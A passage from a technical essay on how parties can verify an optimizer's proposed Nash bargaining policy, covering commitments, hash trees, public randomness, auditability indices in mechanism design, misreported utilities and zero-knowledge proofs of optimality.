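B's own software could alter the entry before signing it. B can guard against this by reading the entry back on a separate computer with separate software. *Enhanced Anonymous Credentials for E-Voting Systems* (2025) describes a similar check for voters, who scan a code with a second device that fetches the recorded ballot and displays the choice in it. *MultiBallot* (Moser and Louistisserand, 2026) uses a similar arrangement for collecting signatures for Swiss popular initiatives, and the check works as long as one of the citizen's two devices is uncompromised.

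Another defence is the Benaloh challenge, named after cryptographer Josh Benaloh. The voting device encrypts the vote and displays the result, or a fingerprint of it, so that the device can no longer change the encrypted vote. The voter then chooses whether to cast the vote or open it. To open it, the device reveals the random numbers it used, and an independent program checks whether the encrypted vote contains the right choice. The voter discards the opened ballot and starts again. A device that alters votes risks exposure because the voter might open any ballot.

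Benaloh (2007), in *Ballot Casting Assurance via Voter-Initiated Poll Station Auditing*, estimates that if people open 1% of ballots to check them, a device is unlikely to alter more than a few hundred without being caught. A few hundred altered ballots hardly matter among 100 million, but in a bargain one altered entry is enough to change the outcome, and a 1% check would miss it 99 times out of 100.

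More frequent challenges help but don't prevent all cheating. Chris Culnane and Vanessa Teague argued that voters have no sensible strategy for deciding when to challenge. Jamroga replies in *Pretty Good Strategies for Benaloh Challenge* that simple random strategies work well enough. Suppose an attacker loses four times as much by getting caught as they gain by successfully changing a ballot, and the voter challenges at most once. In Jamroga's model, if the voter challenges the first ballot with a probability just above 1/6, the attacker does better to cheat only on the second, which the voter always casts. There is a second ballot only if the voter challenges the first, so the attack succeeds about one time in six.

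B can avoid this gamble by checking the entry it actually submits. Elections generally can't let voters do this freely, because a voter who can prove how they voted can sell their vote. A bargain needs the challenge only if the parties must be kept from proving their utilities to outsiders, for instance because someone might bribe them.

### Commitments and deadlines

If the parties submit their entries openly, the last to submit has an advantage, because B could read A's numbers and then choose its own to move the solution in its favour. A commitment prevents this by having B publish a fingerprint of its entry first and the entry itself later. B makes the fingerprint with a hash function, a standard program that turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 64 characters long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint under a good hash function, so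 anyone can recompute the fingerprint to check that B hasn't changed its entry. B's numbers may still be insincere, but B can't tailor them to A's.

B has to add a long random number, called a salt, to its entry before computing the fingerprint. If B's utilities for three policies and its fallback are whole numbers from 0 to 10, there are only 11^4 = 14,641 possible entries. Without the salt, A could quickly compute the fingerprint of every one and see which matches. Ali and Murray describe the same attack on encrypted votes, where an attacker encrypts each option on the ballot and compares the results. There too, the remedy is to mix in random numbers too large to guess.

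If B loses the salt, it cannot prove what it committed to. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void its 2025 election because decrypting the result required keys from all three trustees, and one had lost theirs. The new election would require only two of the three. B could likewise divide its salt and entry among three trustees so that any two could recover them, though those two could then open the commitment early.

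The order of the steps matters as much as the cryptography, because at each step the parties lock in something that could be abused if anyone were able to change it later.

| Stage | What the parties fix | What a later change would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | World model, format, list of parties, tolerance | Someone who has seen the utilities deletes a policy that B favours |
| 2 | Commitments to utilities | B adjusts its numbers after reading A's |
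| 3 | Opened and signed utilities | B raises its fallback after seeing the proposed policy |
| 4 | Policy, and the rule for drawing any lottery | The operator replaces the policy after the audit |

Strict deadlines also block honest corrections. If B discovers at stage 3 that it entered 0.2 instead of 2, A cannot be sure the mistake is real, because B has already seen A's numbers. The parties could require everyone's consent to a correction, or return to stage 2 and let everyone submit again. They also need a rule for a party that refuses to open its commitment. Without one, B could commit to several entries under various pretexts, read A's numbers, and open only the entry that suits it best.

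### One fingerprint for the whole problem

Once the entries are open, the parties use a hash tree to combine the problem file into one fingerprint, which also lets each party confirm its own entry quickly. Suppose the file has four parts: A's entry, B's entry, the world model, and the rules, which include the list of parties and the tolerance. A program computes a fingerprint of each part. It then joins the first two fingerprints and computes a fingerprint of the pair, does the same with the last two, and combines the two results into one, called the root.

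To confirm that its entry is included, B needs only the fingerprint of A's entry and the combined fingerprint of the world model and the rules. B computes the fingerprint of its own entry, combines it with these two in turn, and compares the result with the published root. Each doubling of the number of parts adds one fingerprint to the proof, so the proof for a file with a million parts contains about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. Chrome and Safari already rely on this technique, since they generally require public websites' security certificates to appear in public logs built from hash trees.

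A proof of inclusion is weaker than a full check because it covers only one party's entry. If someone changes B's fallback to 4, A's proof still succeeds. In a small bargain, every party should download the whole file and check every signature in it. Inclusion proofs are useful when there are thousands of parties or when some entries stay hidden, though hiding entries also requires zero-knowledge proofs.

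Two mistakes are possible even if every entry in the file is genuine. The first is including an extra party. Suppose the file lists a party C with the same utilities and fallback as A. The Nash solution now maximizes the square of A's gain times B's gain, so the solution moves to about (7.33, 4.67). B loses 1.33, although B's own utilities and fallback are unchanged. The agreed list of parties lets outsiders check that each party in the file belongs there, just as voting researchers require that outsiders can confirm that each vote came from an eligible voter.

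The second is a missing party. Suppose C is a real party whose utilities and fallback are the same as B's. The true solution is then about (4.67, 7.33). The operator can leave out B or C by showing both the same entry, if each believes the entry is its own. The solution then goes back to (6, 6), and B and C each lose 1.33. Moser and colleagues describe the equivalent attack on voting systems, called a clash attack, in which two corrupted devices produce identical ballots for two voters and the system counts only one. To prevent this, every entry must name its party.

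When the policy arrives, the operator publishes a final fingerprint that covers both the root and the policy. The certificate does not have to be included, because any certificate that a sound checker accepts proves the claim. Each party's checker then begins with a few extra steps:

```
read problem file F and policy π
require hash(root(F), hash(π)) = fingerprint from the public record
for each party i on the agreed list:
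    require exactly one entry for i in F, with a valid signature
require no entries from anyone else
recompute d_i where it comes from a status quo policy
run the optimality check on F, π and the certificate
```

The program must check the same copy of the file that it fingerprinted. If it computes the fingerprint from one copy and then opens another, an attacker can swap the file in between. B must also take the fingerprint from the public record, since one supplied by the optimizer will match whatever file the optimizer supplies. Moser and colleagues warn of such gaps in voting systems, where the methods must be "linked together correctly" even if each one works.

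### Why the fingerprint must be public

An operator that deals with each party separately can give each one a different version of the problem. Suppose it proposes to both the lottery worth (6, 4.4). In A's copy of the file, B's utility for Q is 5 instead of 8, so Q scores 2/4 + 3/2.4 = 1.75. In B's copy, A's utility for Q is 0 instead of 4, so Q scores −2/4 + 6/2.4 = 2. Both copies pass the test, and each party finds its own numbers correct.

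Signatures prevent this as long as nobody signs two versions. But A might sign a false entry for B's copy and the true one for the members A answers to. If there is a single public fingerprint, at least one of those copies won't match it.

Two parties can read the fingerprint to each other over the phone. Larger groups need a public record that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. In MultiBallot, several independent organisations run this record together, and only one has to be honest. One is enough because running the record involves no secrets or random choices, so an honest operator can recompute every step.

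Designers of voting systems have less experience with this part than with the others. According to Moser and colleagues, if the bulletin board fails, every guarantee of verifiability and secrecy fails too. Yet as of 2024, they knew of no real online voting system that used one of the secure designs from the research literature.

The agreement between the parties should state which attacks the record has to withstand. Moser and Louistisserand describe a cautionary case in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen, which planned to introduce online signature collection in 2026. The system's design appears to rely on a fully trusted server. When they reported an attack that a dishonest server could carry out, the provider neither confirmed nor denied it, and replied that the system complied with the law. The canton's law does not specify which attackers the system must resist.

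### Recomputing the disagreement point

A signature shows who entered a disagreement value, but not how it was derived. The value can often be calculated. If the parties would carry on as before without an agreement, their disagreement point is the value of a status quo policy, which the world model can describe like any other policy. Ammann's thesis uses a similar baseline for safety specifications, which might limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing.

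In the running example, suppose the parties can also carry on, which gives each of them a utility of 0.2 and returns them to Start. The status quo policy repeats this action forever. The certificate lists this policy's value to each party, and the checker confirms it with the equation it already uses for the proposed policy. A value of 2 passes, because 0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2. If the certificate lists 4 for B, the checker rejects the file, because 0.2 + 0.9 × 4 is 3.8, not 4. The additional action doesn't affect the solution, because its row in the certificate comes to 0.4/4 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8, below the limit of 3.

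The equation must hold exactly for the disagreement point, because an error in d in either direction favours one of the parties. For the proposed policy, the checker can safely accept a value that is slightly too low. If the exact fractions become too long, the parties can agree to round them. In the example, an error of 0.001 in one party's fallback moves each party's utility by only 0.0005.

To raise its fallback to 4, B would now have to claim a reward of 0.4 per step for carrying on in its own signed utilities. But anyone who controls the world model can still shift the disagreement point. Suppose the model wrongly includes a 10% chance, at each step of the status quo, of an event after which A gets nothing and B continues as before. A's fallback drops to about 1.05, and the Nash solution moves to about (5.53, 6.47). The checker confirms this fallback because it follows correctly from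 the model, so A has to dispute the 10% figure itself.

The status quo is also the wrong baseline if the parties would not carry on as before when talks fail. A might act alone, or a court might impose a settlement. The parties can describe that outcome as a policy in the world model and calculate its value in the same way. If they can't, they have to agree on the numbers, and every party should sign the whole disagreement point, not only its own entry.

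### The policy that runs

The checker examines a policy stored in a file, but the parties' utilities depend on the policy that runs. An operator could obtain a certificate for the lottery worth 6 to each party and then deploy P, which gives A 10 and B 2.

If the policy is a table of actions for each state, anyone with a record of what the system did can check it against the table. For each step, the record needs the state, the action, and the random number used if the policy randomizes. The random numbers have to come from a public source. Otherwise, when the policy calls for P a third of the time, an operator can choose P and attribute it to chance. A single choice of P would not be suspicious, though ten in a row would be, since that happens by chance only once in 59,049 runs of ten.

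The comparison is harder if the system's internal records are secret. Ammann considers confidential computing and supply-chain security relevant, but says both need more work before they fit this problem. Confidential computing uses processors that can sign a statement identifying the program they have loaded. The parties can compare the program's fingerprint with the one on the public record, but they have to trust the processor's manufacturer. Supply-chain security includes ways to show that a running program was built from the source code that the auditors reviewed.

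An auditor can also test the system by giving it invented states and comparing its actions with the table. The system must not be able to distinguish these tests from real use, which is the same condition Benaloh sets for auditing a voting machine. Benaloh warns that even a statistical clue about which ballots people will open is enough to undermine an election.

Matching the table does not guarantee the promised utilities. In Dalrymple's draft, the certified plan would be abstract, and a top-level policy would delegate the detailed work to short-lived policies. "Choose Q" might involve thousands of smaller decisions that the parties' certificate doesn't cover. The world model may also be wrong. Ammann's thesis proposes monitoring the running system to check whether observations remain consistent with the model. If they don't, the parties have a reason to stop and bargain again, even though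 the original certificate was valid.

### Drawing the lottery

A rigged draw would hurt B more than any of the changes to the problem file. The Nash solution gives P probability 1/3 and Q probability 2/3. If A can force the draw to land on P, A gets 10 and B gets 2, instead of an expected 6 each. B could not prove the rigging, because a fair draw also lands on P a third of the time.

Dalrymple's draft suggests taking the random number from a source such as drand, a network of servers that publishes random values at fixed intervals. The drand software page lists Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL and University College London among the organisations that run it. None of them can produce a value alone, and anyone can verify a value once it is published. According to the drand documentation, a good source must be impossible to predict or influence, and Cloudflare describes drand's values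 as unpredictable and unbiased.

Even with a good source of randomness, an operator could rig the draw if it could choose which value to use after seeing them. Each value gives P with probability 1/3, so the operator would need to look at only three on average to find one that suits A. The parties therefore have to publish in advance the policy's fingerprint, the number of a future drand round, and the rule for turning that round's value into a result. For example, they could divide the value by 3 and choose P if the remainder is 0 and Q otherwise. They must also rule out a second draw.

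If enough of drand's operators conspired, they could compute future values early and tell A which round to propose. B can protect itself by committing to a random number before the parties choose the round and revealing it shortly before drand publishes the value. The parties then add the two numbers and divide the sum by 3. Since B could still refuse to reveal its number, they should agree beforehand on a penalty for refusing.

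For a single draw, a fair die works just as well. The parties can meet, agree that 1 or 2 means P and anything else means Q, and watch the roll. Gat's voting scheme likewise uses a transparent lottery machine, because voters can understand it without knowing cryptography and malware cannot change which balls it draws.

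## What a party can detect when the others' preferences are private

Every check so far relies on a problem file that all parties can read. B may not want A to read B's entries, because B's disagreement utility shows how little B would accept and the other entries may reveal business plans or political priorities. If B keeps its entries private, A can no longer run the checker, which needs both parties' numbers. A still knows the world model, the proposed policy, and its own utilities and fallback.

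### What A can test alone

A can check that the proposal leaves it at least as well off as no agreement by calculating the policy's value from A's own rewards and comparing it with A's fallback. In the three-policy problem, R gives A a utility of 5, which is more than its fallback of 2.

While B's values are private, A cannot refute the claim that R is Pareto-optimal. A values P, Q and R at 10, 4 and 5. If B valued them at 2, 8 and 7, the two utilities would add up to 12 under every policy, so any lottery that gave one party more would give the other less, and R would be efficient. In fact, B values R at only 5. Once A and B compare values, they can see that the lottery worth (6, 6) is better for both.

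The same reasoning applies to any other proposal. B's utilities might equal some constant minus A's, so A cannot prove on its own that the proposal is inefficient unless it already knows something about B, for instance that B also prefers a working power station to a broken one.

A claim that R is the Nash bargaining solution is almost as hard for A to refute. Suppose B valued P at 0, Q at 6 and R at 5, with a fallback of 2. In the test for the Nash solution, P and Q would each score 2 (8/3 − 2/3 for P and 2/3 + 4/3 for Q), so R would pass. For any policy that gives A more than its fallback, some utilities for B would make that policy the Nash solution.

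A can refute the Nash claim if it also knows that P would leave B no worse off than no agreement. With two parties, the Nash solution gives each at least half of the largest gain it could get without leaving the other worse off than no agreement. A would gain 8 under P, so the Nash solution must give it a gain of at least 4, which means a utility of at least 6. R gives A a utility of only 5. A still can't refute the weaker claim that R is efficient.

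### Why a refutation may need every party

Suppose a third party, C, has a say. A and B pool their numbers and find that both prefer the lottery worth (6, 6) to R. But C might value P and Q at 3 and R at 5, and so lose 2 from the switch. The three utilities would then add up to 15 under every policy, so R would be efficient.

Even if n − 1 of the n parties share everything they know, they cannot refute an efficiency claim unless they know something about the last party's preferences. That party's utility might equal a constant minus the sum of the others' utilities, so any change that made the others better off would harm it, and every policy would be efficient. Without such knowledge, the n − 1 parties also cannot refute a Nash claim, as long as each of them gets more than its fallback, because the last party's gains might make the ratios in the test add up to exactly n for every option.

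Every party may have to take part in refuting a claim, but none has to reveal much. To refute the claim that R is efficient, someone names a rival, such as the lottery with P at 1/3 and Q at 2/3, and each party says whether it prefers the rival to R. R is not efficient if they all do. To refute a Nash claim, each party states only its own ratio from the test, such as 0.4 for A and 2 for B if the proposal is the even split and the rival is Q.

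This procedure has two weaknesses. Someone has to guess a suitable rival without seeing the utilities, and the parties may answer falsely. For example, B could block even a correct proposal by overstating its ratio.

### The auditability index

Economists have studied the same difficulty in school admissions, auctions and votes. *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2024) considers N people who each submit a private report to an operator. The operator has promised to apply a known mechanism, a rule that turns the reports into an outcome. A deviation is any outcome other than the one the rule gives for those reports. A group detects a deviation if the mechanism could not have produced the group's results, whatever the people outside the group reported.

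The auditability index is the smallest number k such that, for every set of reports and every deviation, some group of at most k people can detect the deviation. If the index is two, there are always two people who can detect the deviation together, but an arbitrary pair may not be able to. An index of one is rarely possible in practice. Grigoryan and Möller prove that a mechanism for assigning objects to people can have an index of one only if some assignments never occur, whatever people report.

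| Mechanism | Auditability index |
|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | 2 |
| Immediate acceptance | 2 |
| First-price auction | 2 |
| Majority vote between two options (N odd) | (N + 1)/2 |
| Deferred acceptance | N |
| Second-price auction | N |

Serial dictatorship lets applicants choose schools one after another in a publicly known order. *Auditability in School Choice*, a short paper by the same two economists, shows that if the authority departs from this rule, two applicants can prove it by comparing their assignments and preferences. The first applicant in the order who gets the wrong school prefers a place that went to someone later, and had the right to choose before that person.

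Under immediate acceptance, each school first admits applicants who ranked it first, in order of priority, then those who ranked it second, and so on. Every admission is final. An applicant who wrongly lost a place can therefore detect the error by comparing rankings and priorities with the person who received it.

Under deferred acceptance, admissions are provisional until the end. Applicants apply to their favourite school, which holds those with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants try their next choice, where they may push out someone the school was holding. Suppose schools S and T have one place each. Applicant 1 prefers S, then T, and applicant 2 prefers T, then S, but each has the lowest priority at their favourite school and the highest at the other. If nobody else applies to S or T, both get their first choice.

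Now suppose the authority swaps applicants 1 and 2. The swap could be legitimate. A third applicant might have applied to S and pushed out applicant 1, who then pushed applicant 2 out of T. Applicant 2 would then have gone to S and pushed out the third applicant, who ended up at an unrelated school. To rule this out, applicants 1 and 2 have to ask every other applicant. In immediate acceptance, an applicant always loses a place because of the person who ends up with it, but in deferred acceptance the cause may be someone who held it only briefly.

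Publishing more data does not necessarily help. Grigoryan and Möller show that the index of deferred acceptance remains N even if the authority publishes every assignment, every preference ranking and each school's admission cutoff, since a single applicant's unpublished priority score could still explain the swap. School districts face a trade-off, because applicants cannot gain by misstating their preferences under deferred acceptance. This may be why many large American districts have switched to it from immediate acceptance since the early 2000s.

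The index also determines how much a partial audit can detect. If the index is 2, a random 90% of the reports will include those of both people needed to expose a deviation about 81% of the time. If it is N, a carefully chosen deviation escapes even an auditor who sees 99% of the reports.

### What carries over to bargaining

The closest match to an efficiency claim is a veto rule, which adopts an option unless somebody objects. An objector can detect alone that the operator adopted the option despite the objection, but only all N people together can show that the operator dropped an option nobody objected to. Proposing R instead of the lottery worth (6, 6) implies that somebody would object to the lottery, and only A and B together can show that nobody would.

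The argument about the missing party shows that the Nash bargaining solution has an index of n when parties may have any utilities. This does not follow from the result for deferred acceptance, and Grigoryan and Möller do not study bargaining. Their definition requires a mechanism that prescribes a single outcome, so it does not apply directly to a claim that a policy is merely efficient, since many policies can be.

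No one has proved how far the index falls when the parties know something about one another, such as each other's fallbacks or the sign of certain rewards. The example in which A knew that P would not harm B suggests the effect could be large. Grigoryan and Möller also leave open how much computation it takes to decide whether a given group can detect a deviation.

### Deviations with an innocent explanation

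In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) study which deviations from the promised rules an auctioneer could profit from without being detected. The auctioneer contacts each bidder privately, as if by telephone. A deviation is safe if what each bidder sees has an innocent explanation, meaning that the promised rules would have produced the same observations for some possible bids by the others. A mechanism is credible if no safe deviation would earn the auctioneer more than following the rules.

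In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the winner bids $100 and the next bid is $60, the auctioneer can still charge $99, and the winner cannot tell that this is an overcharge, because somebody might have bid $99. Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer the full bid on every lot.

Their main result concerns auctions that maximize the seller's expected revenue, in a standard model where bidders' private valuations are independent draws from the same distribution and only the winner pays. The first-price auction, where the winner pays what they bid, is the only credible one of these that takes a single sealed bid from each bidder. The ascending auction is the only credible one in which honesty is always a bidder's best strategy. The seller can therefore have any two of sealed bids,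 honest bidding and credibility, but not all three.

The first-price auction is credible because winners can check the price against their own bids. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer could invent rival bids, but the real bidder might then drop out. These results depend on what the auctioneer wants. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that if the seller's cost is private, even the revenue-maximizing first-price auction stops being credible.

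Under the Nash bargaining solution, a party cannot check its own result in a comparable way, because what A should get depends on B's utilities. Suppose an operator that favours A proposes the even split, worth (7, 5), and keeps both entries private. Under the agreed rules, B would see the same result if A's fallback were 4, and A would see it if B valued P at 4, Q at 10 and R at 5. Each party's result therefore has an innocent explanation, so the deviation is safe.

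The two explanations contradict the true entries, so A and B can tell they are false once they talk. Akbarpour and Li prove more generally that when participants share information in larger groups, the operator gains no safe deviations, so a credible mechanism stays credible.

### Insincere utilities

No certificate would show that the parties reported their utilities honestly, even if every party could read the whole file. Signatures and commitments establish who submitted an entry and when, but not whether that party reported it honestly.

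Suppose A reports that Q is worth 2 to it when it is really worth 4. In the reported problem, P gives gains of (8, 0) and Q gives gains of (0, 6), so the even split between them becomes the Nash solution, with reported gains of (4, 3). The certificate is valid because P scores 8/4 + 0/3 = 2, Q scores 0/4 + 6/3 = 2 and R scores 3/4 + 3/3 = 1.75, none of which exceeds 2. A's true utility rises from 6 to 7, and B's falls to 5.

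B can do the same by reporting that P is worth −1 instead of 2. Each result in the table comes with a valid certificate.

| Reports | Nash solution of the reported problem | True utilities (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | P with probability 1/3, Q with 2/3 | (6, 6) |
| Only A misreports | P with probability 1/2, Q with 1/2 | (7, 5) |
| Only B misreports | P with probability 1/6, Q with 5/6 | (5, 7) |
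| Both misreport | R | (5, 5) |

If these are the only options, neither party does worse by misreporting, whatever the other does. If both misreport, they end up with R, which is worse for both than the honest solution. The checker still certifies R as efficient and as the Nash solution.

*Lying in negotiations*, an online essay, argues that this weakness affects every bargaining solution that depends only on the parties' utilities and fallback. The essay assumes that one player knows the other's utilities and so can work out which outcome each possible set of reported utilities would produce, then report the set that leads to the outcome it likes best. If B knew A's utilities, for example, it could report a utility of −10 for P. The Nash solution would then be Q with certainty, worth 8 to B and 4 to A. B's possible false reports are the same hypothetical utilities that stop A from refuting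 a proposal alone.

Misreporting preferences does limited damage in some settings. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) treats misreporting as a game between two people who divide several goods under the Nash solution or certain others. One kind of stable outcome, where neither gains by changing their report, is roughly what the two would get if they traded on their true preferences in a competitive market with equal budgets. *Misrepresentation of utilities in bargaining* finds a similar link to market outcomes for any number of people who exchange goods, under a mild assumption about their preferences. Both results concern the division of goods, so they don't show that the damage is limited for policies in a general world model.

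Another approach is to check some of the reports. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design Without Distributional Information* (Dai et al., 2025) studies a planner who allocates a resource over many rounds, without payments and without knowing how people's utilities are distributed. The planner cannot make honest reporting exactly an equilibrium, but costly audits can bring behaviour close to it. In the full version, *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025), the bound on the number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A one-off bargain has no later rounds to penalize a lie in, and an auditor can check a reported cost much more easily than a reported value.

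### Verifying that honesty pays

The parties could instead choose a truthful mechanism, one in which nobody can gain from a false report. They would then have to trust whoever says it is truthful. In *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, Brânzei and Procaccia (2014) look for mechanisms whose truthfulness each participant can verify with an efficient program.

In a simple test case, n people report their locations along a line and the mechanism decides where to build a facility. Everyone wants it as close as possible. The mechanism must be a decision tree in which each branching point compares two reported locations and each endpoint places the facility at a weighted average of the reports. For every person and every pair of endpoints, the verifier solves small linear programs to check whether that person could get closer to the facility by lying to move the result from one endpoint to the other.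 If it finds no such lie, the mechanism is truthful. The verifier's running time is polynomial in the number of people and the size of the tree.

Building at the median location is truthful and minimizes the total distance, but its decision tree grows exponentially with the number of people, n. Among deterministic trees of manageable size, even the best truthful mechanisms can produce a total distance on the order of n/log n times the minimum. Brânzei and Procaccia construct randomized trees of manageable size that stay truthful whatever the random draw and whose expected total distance is within any chosen percentage of the minimum.

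Their verifier covers only facility location. The Nash bargaining solution cannot be verified as truthful, because A's false report about Q is a counterexample that anyone can check. Parties that insist on a truthful mechanism must give up the Nash solution, at least for problems like this one.

### Publish, appoint an auditor, or prove

The simplest way to restore the full check is to publish every utility after all parties have committed to theirs. Any party, journalist or regulator can then run a checker. But the utilities stay public permanently. If A later negotiates with someone else, the new partner may know that A would accept anything above 2, and B can tailor its lies to A's preferences the next time they bargain.

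An auditor can see the utilities under a duty of confidentiality and run the checker for everyone. Because the index is n, the auditor needs every entry, not just a sample. The parties have to trust the auditor's honesty and security, although each could appoint its own auditor, just as each can commission its own checker. Auditors with access to records can find many problems. Grigoryan and Möller cite the inspector general of Chicago's school board, who audited more than 18,200 elementary school admissions and found that nearly 6,900 failed. But official auditors also miss errors. When an error kept students in Boston from applying to the city's selective schools in 2020, a student's tutor discovered it, not the district's internal audit. If a party disputes the verdict in court, the auditor may have to disclose every entry to defend it.

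The optimizer could also use a zero-knowledge proof to prove its claim without revealing the utilities. No auditor then has to see them, but producing the proof takes more computation, and the parties have to rely on cryptography that few of them can inspect.

Even a perfect proof cannot stop a party from inferring some of the others' preferences from the policy itself. Suppose A learns only that the lottery with P at 1/3 and Q at 2/3 is the exact Nash solution. No policy may score more than 2 in the test, and the lottery scores 2, so P and Q must each score exactly 2. A's ratio for P is 8/4 = 2, so B's must be 0, and A can deduce that P is worth no more to B than no agreement. A's ratio for Q is 2/4, so B's must be 1.5, which means B gains 1.5 times as much from Q as from the lottery.

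## Zero-knowledge proofs of optimality

A zero-knowledge proof would let A confirm that a policy is the Nash bargaining solution without seeing B's utilities. In such a proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a public statement is true. The prover knows a secret, called the witness, that makes the statement true, and the verifier learns only that the witness exists.

In a textbook example, a prover has coloured every point of a graph red, green or blue so that each line joins two different colours, and wants to prove this without showing the colouring. The prover swaps the three colours at random and publishes a commitment to each point's new colour. The verifier picks a line at random, and the prover opens the commitments at its two ends. The verifier sees two different colours, but after the random swap these could be any two, so they reveal nothing about the original colouring. If the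 graph has 100 lines and no valid colouring exists, the verifier has at least a 1/100 chance of catching the prover in each round. After 1,000 rounds with fresh swaps, the chance that the prover has not been caught is below one in 20,000.

Modern systems replace the rounds of messages between prover and verifier with one short file that anyone can check later. The prover turns the calculation into an equation between polynomials, and the verifier tests it at a random point. A false equation of degree ten million holds at no more than ten million points, out of roughly 10^76. The point comes from a hash of the prover's messages, so the prover cannot choose one where a false equation holds.

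### The certificate as a secret witness

For a bargain, the public part contains the world model, the policy, the tolerance and a commitment to each party's utilities and fallback. The witness contains the utility and fallback entries, the random numbers that open the commitments, and the certificate. The statement to be proved is that the entries match the commitments and satisfy every condition in the checker. The certificate must also stay secret because it lists what the policy is worth to B in each state.

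The prover needs the checker in the form of a circuit, which is a list of equations that use only addition and multiplication. The checker divides by the parties' gains, and division is expensive in a circuit. Angel, Blumberg and colleagues, in *Efficient Representation of Numerical Optimization Problems for SNARKs*, explain how to avoid it: instead of calculating 30/x, the prover supplies the result r and the circuit checks that r × x = 30. The Nash test can avoid division by multiplying both sides by the gains. If the proposal gives the two parties gains of g_A and g_B, the test becomes

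(v_A − d_A) g_B + (v_B − d_B) g_A ≤ 2 g_A g_B.

The limit on the right is 32 for the lottery worth (6, 6) and 30 for the even split, worth (7, 5).

| Option | Left side for (6, 6) | Limit minus left side | Left side for (7, 5) | Limit minus left side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 32 | 0 | 24 | 6 |
| Q | 32 | 0 | 36 | −6 |
| R | 24 | 8 | 24 | 6 |

The verifier must confirm that none of these differences is negative without seeing them. Numbers in a circuit wrap around at a huge prime p, so −6 becomes p − 6, a positive number with about 77 digits. The circuit therefore requires the prover to write each difference with at most 32 binary digits. The prover can write 8 as 1000, but p − 6 needs far more than 32 binary digits, so no valid proof exists for the even split.

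Multiplying by a public number takes almost no work in a circuit of this kind. In the model with 20 states and four actions, an ordinary checker does about 5,400 multiplications, but most of them involve a public probability. Only about 160 multiply two secret numbers, a weight and a reward. The tests for negative numbers would add a few thousand equations, still a small number for current systems.

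### Proving the check instead of the search

Otti, a compiler by Angel and colleagues, shows how much work a prover avoids by keeping the search out of the circuit. It takes an optimization problem written in C and produces a circuit that checks a certificate of optimality. An ordinary solver finds the answer and the certificate outside the circuit.

A circuit that runs the solver itself would be enormous. Circuits cannot have loops of unknown length, so it must include the largest number of rounds the solver could ever need, and it must also handle memory lookups at secret locations. An earlier compiler produced more than a million multiplications for a linear program with three variables and three equations, while Otti handled one with 2,750 variables and 398 equations in 3.6 million constraints.

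On a large server, Otti took between 0.1 and 19 seconds to produce a proof. Its proofs for linear programs were smaller than 100 kilobytes and took less than a second to check. Producing a proof took on average 40 times as long as just solving the linear program.

Angel and colleagues did not test Otti on a bargaining problem, but it should handle the Nash test, because finding the best rival lottery is a linear program once the gains fix the weights. However, Otti rounds numbers to 32 binary digits after the point and treats two numbers as equal if they differ by less than a set threshold. It cannot store the probability 1/3 exactly, so the parties' tolerance would have to cover the rounding error.

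Otti also handles some machine-learning problems that have no exact certificate of this kind. Under certain conditions, a model's parameters are optimal when no training example would change them, and the prover can show this one example at a time. For a dataset of 6,598 examples, the full proof exceeded the server's memory, so the circuit covered only half of them. If the sample is random and the prover must commit to the solution before seeing the sample, a solution that fails on one example goes undetected half the time, and one that fails on ten goes undetected about once in a thousand times. Angel and colleagues expect a solution that fails on only a few examples to be close to the best but have not worked out how close. They tested simple linear classifiers, so the results are little evidence about a policy that is a large neural network.

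Keeping the certificate private takes more computing resources when the parties forbid lotteries and the certificate is a long log of reasoning. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that the first practical zero-knowledge protocol for such logs is less efficient than ordinary proof checkers. The protocol's memory use grows with the size of the fully expanded proof.

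### Hidden systems and very large models

*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove that a secret system has a public property, for example that a device requesting a network address never waits forever. The prover commits to the system, so nobody can swap it for another before or after the proof. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme helped to fund the work.

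Their faster method could help with world models that have too many states to list. It describes the system and its certificate by formulas and uses Farkas' lemma to show that no state violates the required conditions. The lemma's multipliers are part of the secret witness. For a model with about two million states, producing the proof took 25 minutes and checking it took three. The computation required depends on the number of conditions rather than the number of states. That model had 2,847 conditions, but the prover ran out of memory on a scheduler with only about 1,200 states and 38,427 conditions.

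The method does not yet cover probabilities or rewards, so it cannot prove that a policy is optimal. It also publishes the certificate and hides only the system. Berrang and colleagues warn that a certificate can reveal the system it describes, and designing certificates that don't is an open problem. A bargaining proof would prevent this leak by keeping the certificate secret, as part of the witness.

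### Who still sees the utilities

The prover has to know the witness, so if the optimizer's operator produces the proof, the operator sees everyone's utilities. The proof then hides A's and B's utilities only from each other. Ismayilov notes that hiring someone else to produce the proof exposes the data to them as well.

The alternative is to compute the solution jointly on inputs that nobody sees. In a simple version, B splits the utility 8 into three random-looking numbers, such as 57, 90 and 61, whose sum, 208, leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 100. Each of three servers receives one of these numbers, called a share. The servers can add two parties' utilities by adding their shares, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them.

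*A Verifiable Multiparty Computation Solver for the Assignment Problem* (Lorünser, Wohner and Krenn, 2022) uses this approach to assign flights to take-off and landing slots. Rival airlines don't want to reveal how much each delay would cost them. The servers find the cheapest assignment and keep a hidden price for each flight and each slot. The assignment is optimal if, for every flight and slot, their two prices add up to no more than the cost of pairing them, and all the prices together add up to the cost of the assignment. With 100 flights, the servers prove 10,000 of these inequalities without revealing the prices or the costs.

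With 100 flights, the fastest solver took 188 seconds on data from the airport problem. Producing the proof took 72 seconds and checking it took 0.75. But Lorünser and colleagues adapted a different solver to compute the hidden prices, and that one took 869 seconds. All these tests ran on one computer with no network delay. With 50 flights, a delay of 20 milliseconds between servers raised the fastest solver's time from 35 seconds to 978.

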